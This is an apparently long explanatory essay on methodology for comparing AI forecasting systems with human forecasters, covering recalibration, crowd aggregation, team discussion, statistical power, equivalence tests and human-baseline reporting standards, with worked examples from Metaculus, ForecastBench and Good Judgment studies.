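Developers often correct an AI system's probabilities, usually with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form is the same formula as extremizing. Metaculus found that this improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016 in the first half of 2025. Such corrections are a problem only when researchers apply them to the AI's forecasts and not to the human ones.

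In the three-person example, extremizing the AI's 0.72 by √3 gives 0.84, which scores 0.0266, better than the human mean's 0.0625. Extremizing the human mean by the same factor gives 0.87, which scores 0.0168, so the AI loses again.

The AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters also depended on this step:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One AI run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten AI runs | 0.1140 |
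| Ten runs plus a supervising agent | 0.1125 |
| Superforecaster median, not recalibrated | 0.1110 |
| AI after recalibration by √3 | 0.1076 |

The AI trailed before recalibration. Alur and colleagues took the recalibration factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to these questions, which is a good safeguard against overfitting. When they fitted the recalibration to a different set of questions, the AI scored 0.1104, which would have cut its lead to 0.0006.

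The paper also corrects the human forecasts, a step it calls "arguably required" for a fair comparison. The AI still led, but its lead must have been smaller than the original one, which was already not statistically significant. The result suggests that the AI and the humans performed about equally well on these questions, and it gives little reason to think the AI was better.

In 2024, FutureSearch proposed testing whether an AI would still beat the crowd if the human forecasts got the same processing. FiveThirtyNine's lead over the Metaculus crowd depended on Platt scaling, but its developers did not run such a test.

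Recalibrating only the AI's forecasts is defensible if the claim is that a finished product beats the raw median of a human panel, which a customer may reasonably want to know. But an organization that sells human forecasts can easily extremize them too, so the result doesn't show that the AI has better judgment than the people.

### One AI against a crowd

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader thought it unfair to compare a single model with the superforecasters' median. The reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

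The objection fits that comparison well because the institute's own entries make one forecast per question, while the superforecasters' median combined about eight. GPT-4.5 trailed that median by 0.02. If the superforecasters typically differed from their mean by 10 percentage points, the identity implies that the mean would beat the average superforecaster by 0.01, half of GPT-4.5's gap. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the actual spread and the institute used a median.

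The usual reply is that many AI systems also combine multiple forecasts. The AIA Forecaster combines ten runs, and Metaculus reports that 86% of the winning bots in its fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. The objection is therefore much weaker against the 2026 parity claim, which relied on systems from Cassi and xAI that do the same.

But averaging ten runs of one model is not much like averaging ten people's forecasts. Averaging ten runs improved the AIA Forecaster's score by 0.0042. By the identity, this improvement equals the variance of the runs, so they typically differed from their average by only six or seven percentage points. If the runs were independent draws from the same system, averaging a thousand of them would improve the score by only about another 0.0005, because the errors they share would remain.

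Combining forecasts from different models helps more, if the forecasts differ enough. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at Mantic, tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own, but the best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because those two models' forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the exact numbers mean little. But the result fits the theory that a forecaster whose errors differ from everyone else's can add more than a slightly better one who makes the same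 errors as the others.

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support:

| Human side | AI side | Claim that an AI win would support |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, each scored separately | One system | The system is more accurate than a typical member of the group |
| A group's combined forecast | One system | The system could replace the group |
| A team | A team of equal size, combined by the same rule | These AI systems are a better pool of forecasters than these people |
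| The best person, chosen on earlier questions | The best system, chosen the same way | The best available AI is better than the best available person |
| People, combined and corrected as well as possible | AI systems, combined and corrected as well as possible | A client who wants accuracy should buy the AI forecasts |

A mismatched comparison can still be informative when the disadvantaged side wins. If a single forecast from one model beats a crowd's median, the model has passed a harder test than a matched comparison would have been. A loss, such as that of Halawi and colleagues' system, is harder to interpret.

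Even when both sides use the same number of forecasts, a model run costs much less than a person's time. The superforecasters' guaranteed pay in 2024 was $195 per question, while the top 15 bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament spent about $1.40. A client with a fixed budget would care little that one side had used more forecasts.

### Discussion also combines information

People can combine what they know by talking to each other before anyone averages their forecasts. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from the Good Judgment Project. In its first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. They also randomly assigned some volunteers to receive 45 minutes of training in probability. In the second year, they repeated the comparison between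 teams and people working alone, and added the superforecaster teams.

The table gives average individual scores, not scores for combined forecasts, on questions open for at least a month. All the regular forecasters shown had the probability training. Each score is half the published value, which is on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
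| Year 1, alone | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Year 2, in a superforecaster team | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first-year experiment, seeing other people's forecasts improved accuracy and working in a team improved it more, and both differences were highly significant. The researchers assigned people at random, so the teams' advantage didn't come from attracting better forecasters. Teams also got extra instruction in how to work together, so the benefit can't be attributed to conversation alone. The superforecasters' lead is not a comparable test of teamwork, because the project chose them for their accuracy and they made almost five times as many forecasts per question as members of regular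 teams.

The teams' advantage grew as a question went on. Among trained forecasters, it rose from between 5% and 13% in the first week to about a third in the last week. This supports part of Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench. The superforecasters worked together for only a few days, so they probably got some of the early benefit of teamwork but missed the larger benefit that comes later.

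Improving individual forecasts doesn't always improve the combined forecast by as much. Discussion reduces people's errors, but it also makes their forecasts more alike, so averaging them removes less error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which seeing other people's predictions sometimes made the combined forecast worse. In the Good Judgment Project, teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, but by Tetlock's figures they beat the simple crowd by only about 10%.

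Team members can also make the same mistake. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams had an average score of 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 for untrained people working alone.

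AI developers have tried something similar to discussion. The AIA Forecaster's supervising agent, which investigates disagreements among the ten runs, did slightly better than the simple mean of the runs' forecasts. But when Alur and colleagues tested a supervisor that read the runs but did no new research, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean.

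## What a credible claim has to show

Researchers often describe their human baselines too briefly for others to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that ask AI models questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated a time limit for the people. Forecasting studies have similar gaps. Three of the four early comparisons with volunteer crowds don't report how many people contributed to the crowd's forecast on each question.

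### Published standards

Several published standards each cover part of the problem. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines across AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists the faults they documented, including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different tests for people and models, and results without a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the same review for a complaint that fits forecasting well: developers call a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

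STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology, but its items on human baselines would suit almost any test. Under STREAM, a report should describe who the participants were, how the researchers recruited them, how well they did, how their test differed from the AI's, and what the researchers did to get their best performance. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The report should also state what result would have proved the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote that down beforehand. These items cover only reporting, so a study could satisfy all of them with a weak baseline, provided that it described the weakness.

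*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that researchers should justify their number of questions, report the smallest difference they could have detected, say which analyses they planned in advance, and explain how they handled multiple comparisons and questions that are related to each other.

For forecasting backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Their example is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no from the test date and the fact that the question has already resolved. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, which is too few to change the main result.

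They also recommend openly giving the AI system the crowd's forecast and scoring only its improvement on that forecast. ForecastBench already does something close to this in its market scores.

Another recommendation is to test systems over several separate periods, because one large event can decide many questions at once. Suppose every question in a set depends on a toss-up election. A system that forecasts 50% each time scores 0.25 whoever wins. A system that picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly scores 0.01 if it picked correctly and 0.81 if it didn't. Its expected score is 0.41, which is much worse, but half the time it will be at the top of the leaderboard. People do this too. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had set out to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than the accuracy of each answer.

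Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these problems have inflated the published results. The problems they list are reasons to check a claim, and some claims will pass that check.

Good Judgment's proposal is the most demanding. Hatch wants equal conditions for both sides and "enough questions to matter", but doesn't say how many. Good Judgment later added requirements for continuous updating, several question formats and time horizons, and an open dashboard that shows everyone's forecasts.

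### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Most claims that an AI matches human forecasters rest on a significance test, which starts by assuming that the two are equally accurate. In a small contest, the test can easily miss a real difference in accuracy.

The spring 2026 contest between Metaculus's Pros and bots shows how much this matters. The bots scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points each way, which is 1.98 standard errors for a sample of this size. That gives the standard error and, from it, the standard deviation of the score on a single question:

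standard error = 3.62 / 1.98 ≈ 1.82

standard deviation = 1.82 × √99 ≈ 18

The typical swing on one question was therefore about 14 times the average gap. If the Pros really were better by 1.25 points, a contest of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. The number of questions needed to find it 80% of the time is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)²

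Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 18.15 and a gap of 1.25, n is about 1,650 questions. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, the contest would take more than five years, and neither the bots nor the Pros would stay the same for that long.

Halving a forecaster's lead quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates that an AI system with a true Brier score lead of 0.02 over market prices would need about 350 resolved forecasts to show it reliably, and one with a lead of 0.01 would need about four times as many. Confirming Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions would take around 1,300 shared questions, assuming that this lead varies as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market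 did.

A researcher who wants to show that two sides are equal needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With a margin of five points, the data must rule out both that the bots are worse by five or more and that they are better by five or more. Running a one-sided test at the 5% level in each direction is in practice the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

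| Contest | Bots' score | 90% interval | Margin of 5 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.28 to 1.78 | Passes | Fails |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −5.5 to 5.0 | Fails | Fails |
| Both together | About −1.0 | About −3.6 to 1.6 | Passes | Fails |

The intervals are calculated from the published results. The summer contest is weaker evidence of equality than the spring contest because its uncertainty is much larger. This is so even though the summer score that Wilson reports is closer to zero, which looks better for the bots.

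Failing the test with a margin of three points means only that the data can't rule out a three-point advantage for the Pros. If the two sides were exactly equal and scores varied as they did in the spring, a little over 300 questions would give an 80% chance of passing with that margin.

The claim then depends on the margin, and a reasonable one is hard to choose. A margin of five points is equivalent to the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and giving it 57%. That is a small difference, but the first- and ninth-ranked Pros in the spring contest were only 4.7 points apart, so a margin of five would make nearly the whole Pro team interchangeable. Three seems more sensible for a claim that bots match Pros. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that passes. Schoenegger and colleagues did not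 do this in the twelve-model study.

An equivalence test can also strengthen a claim. Alur and colleagues say in their abstract that their AIA Forecaster "achieves performance equal to human superforecasters", based on a lead of 0.0034 with p = 0.15. Those figures imply a 90% interval within 0.01 of zero in both directions. The superforecasters led the public by 0.034 on the same questions, so a margin of 0.01 would have been fairly strict, and the system would have passed. This calculation depends on the p-value, which may be too optimistic because many of the 498 results are the same question scored at different dates. It also doesn't address other problems with the result, such as possible leakage.

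### What has to be equal and what only has to be disclosed

The questions, closing time and scoring rule can and should be the same for people and software, even though the two work too differently for everything to be equal. If any of these differ, the result depends on estimates of question difficulty, as the 2026 ForecastBench claim does.

Asking everyone on the same day is slow because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. A quicker method is to replay past questions and let an AI system search only a stored collection of old articles, so that it can't find later news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers still need to check whether results from such replays agree with live performance. The model may also have learned the outcomes in training, so Paleka and colleagues suggest treating its release date, rather than its stated training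 cutoff, as the latest date its training data could cover. They got one version of GPT-4o to describe a meeting held two weeks after its official cutoff, although they concede that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports.

The AI system and the human forecasters should have access to the same information. If one side sees a market price or the crowd's forecast, the other should too. The AI may read ten times as many public documents as a person, since the person could have read them. But if the AI has a paid news service and the people don't, access is unequal, and the organizer should say so.

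Time can't be equal in any useful sense, because a bot can do much more in an hour than a person can. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, comes close by giving experts and AI systems the same limits on time and computing. The experts also spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. A forecasting study need only report how much time people had, how much they used, and whether they could revise their forecasts.

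Pay affects how hard people try, which isn't a concern with a model, so a study should report how much participants were paid and whether accuracy affected the amount. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the amount spent per question, which the developer should disclose along with the software around the model. The survey of forecasting agents cites a pilot audit of 12 papers that found gaps in the reporting of both.

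Proposals differ most on who should be in the human baseline group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which supports a claim about people in general. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as its baseline. That supports a claim about experts, although picking the best score afterwards lets luck raise the baseline somewhat. No major forecasting comparison has used a representative sample. ForecastBench's public survey comes closest, but three quarters of its participants were under 35.

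### People who use AI

An AI assistant can improve a person's forecasts a good deal. In a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and others, 991 people could consult an assistant while forecasting. Those whose assistant was based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose older assistant gave no forecasts. The range covers two versions of the GPT-4 Turbo assistant, one of which the researchers designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. Both helped by a similar amount, so good advice can't be the whole explanation.

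GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and current models could have a quite different effect. But an effect of that size could matter more than the choice of human group. If an assistant had cut the public's 2024 error on ForecastBench by 24%, their score would have fallen from 0.121 to 0.092, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.096. The real improvement might have been smaller, because people who consult the same assistant make more similar mistakes.

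Researchers now restrict participants' use of AI in different ways. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 paid participants could use AI tools to look things up but were told not to rely on them exclusively. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which makes heavy use of a chatbot tedious but not impossible. *TasteVal* gave everyone the same AI coding assistant but barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, which isolates the skill being tested. A forecasting contest could similarly allow AI for finding documents but not for estimating probabilities, but nobody could enforce that rule on people working at home for several days.

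Metaculus's Pros now work with language models, and Good Judgment says it has incorporated AI across its work. The most skilled human baselines therefore probably include some AI help, and the amount of help is likely to grow. If the Pros start from a model's forecast and adjust it, a near-tie with the bots could mean that their adjustments add little, rather than that AI has reached the level of unaided experts. The Pros could also have used AI in mid-2025, when they were ahead by 20 points, so they were clearly adding something then.

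Serious forecasters are giving up working without AI, but people without AI are still the right baseline for a claim about human judgment. Such a baseline is also useful for measuring progress because it doesn't improve every time a new model comes out. The superforecasters' answers from July 2024 may be closer to it than anything researchers could collect today. A government deciding whether to pay for human forecasts needs to know whether people with the best tools they can get improve on the AI's forecast enough to justify the cost.

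Contest organizers could learn a lot by randomly assigning some forecasters to work without AI. At a minimum, they can ask forecasters which tools they used. Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to list their search terms in 2024, and it would be easy to ask about AI tools on the same form.

### Which questions the claim covers

AI systems and people have mostly competed on questions that resolve within a few months and concern topics with plenty of recent news or data. Results on those questions may not hold for other kinds.

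Paleka and colleagues show how much a benchmark depends on the available questions. Polymarket has many questions on sports and cryptocurrency, and Manifold has personal ones such as "Will I go to the gym today?" Their criticism that ForecastBench is heavily skewed toward security is overstated. Although 3,220 of the roughly 6,400 questions in its bank came from a database of armed conflict, equal sampling from each source reduced that database's share to roughly a tenth of the questions that forecasters received. The criticism that the dataset questions follow a handful of templates is fair.

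Hatch expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable. He considers geopolitics, policy, new technology and the behavior of institutions the hard cases, and says nobody has run a direct contest on them. That is true of contests against superforecasters but not in general, since the Metaculus contests include questions on politics, geopolitics, law and technology. Those contests lack long-horizon questions. A question about the next five years takes five years to score, and by then the AI system that answered it will be obsolete.

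Conditional questions are about what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. They matter because most policy decisions take this form. In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and declined to guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

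Tests that use conditional forecasts need many questions because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a contest needs about 1,500 questions to get 300 that can be scored.

Causal questions are even harder. If voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already bad, a forecaster can correctly predict a bad economy after a Democratic win even if the Democrats do nothing to cause it. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. The game is far simpler than the world, so it can give at most an early indication of how much accuracy drops from ordinary questions to causal ones.

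Both people and AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human forecasters and AI systems both gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2026. A 5% event should happen one time in twenty, so one miss proves little, but Alexander describes it as part of a yearly pattern of underestimating AI progress. If people and AI systems share that bias, they could tie on such questions while both being badly wrong, which is a good reason to report absolute scores as well as the gap between them.

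### Where the standards conflict

No contest could meet all these demands at a reasonable cost. At the 2024 superforecasters' guaranteed pay of $195 per question, 1,650 questions would cost about $320,000. Good Judgment's minimum of 16 superforecasters per question would double this, even if no one updated their forecasts. Participants' pay in the public survey came to only $37.50 per question, but they had three minutes for each answer.

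With a fixed budget, an organizer has to choose between many questions and a lot of human effort on each. A claim of parity requires many questions, because a small sample can't rule out a meaningful gap. For a claim that AI beats the best that people can do, human effort matters more. A contest with 100 questions and a full team working for months could support the second claim if the AI won by a wide margin, but would probably be inconclusive if the scores were close.

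Good Judgment's open dashboard also conflicts with its demand for a fair test. If people's forecasts are public while a question is open, a bot can copy them, which is why Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prevent copying among AI systems by having each participant publish a scrambled code before the deadline, computed from its forecasts and a secret random number. After the deadline, each participant reveals its forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. Participants therefore can't copy each other before the deadline or change their answers later. Anyone can register, though, so a developer could still enter under many names and advertise the one that did best.

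Experts also disagree about whether trading profits are good evidence of forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a developer making a final claim should ideally test the system by trying to make money on live prediction markets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They cite a 57-day trial by Zhang and colleagues in which six AI models traded with real money. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was about 1%. The models' forecasting ability can hardly have differed that much between the two sites, so profits are a poor measure of accuracy, even if they are what an investor cares about.

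Even an organization that can't afford 1,650 questions can meet many of the standards, because they cost almost nothing. A researcher can state the margin, the rule for choosing entrants and the method of combining forecasts in advance, and afterwards report how many people answered, how long they took, what they earned and whether they used AI.

### The standards applied

In the table, "live" means that both sides made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

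| Comparison | Same questions | Live | Enough precision for the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the Metaculus crowd, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a clear loss | One forecast against a crowd's median |
| Twelve models and the Metaculus crowd, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | No, with 31 questions | Human median recorded early, from an unknown number of people |
| Halawi and colleagues' system and five crowds, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, for an overall loss | In the "win", only the AI could choose its questions |
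| FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd, 2024 | Yes | No | No, with a lead of 0.002 | Likely leakage, and recalibration of the bot only |
| Models and both human groups on ForecastBench, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the superforecasters' lead | Very different time and pay for the two human groups |
| Newer models and the 2024 public, 2025 | No | Yes | Unclear, with no new public score | An old survey that took people an hour |
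| Newer models and the 2024 superforecasters, 2026 | No | Yes | No equivalence test | Dependence on estimates of question difficulty |
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters, 2025 | Yes | No | Perhaps, with a margin of 0.01 | Recalibration of only the AI in the main result |
| AIA Forecaster and market prices, 2025 | Yes | No | Borderline, for a loss | Some thinly traded markets |
| AI and the market on Fed decisions, 2026 | Yes | No | No, with about 14 decisions | An AI that relied on market prices |
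| Pros and the ten best bots, 2026 | Yes | Yes | In spring, with a margin of 5 but not 3 | Discussion among the Pros but not the bots |
| Metaculus Cup, 2025–26 | Partly | Yes | No, with about 50 questions | Ranks that depend on participation |

A claim that met the standards would be too long for a headline. For the spring 2026 contest, it could read:

On 99 questions that resolved within a few months, the combined forecast of ten bots was 1.25 head-to-head points less accurate than that of ten paid Metaculus Pros. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points less accurate to 2.37 points more accurate. The bots were chosen for their scores on other questions, and the Pros could confer and use AI tools.
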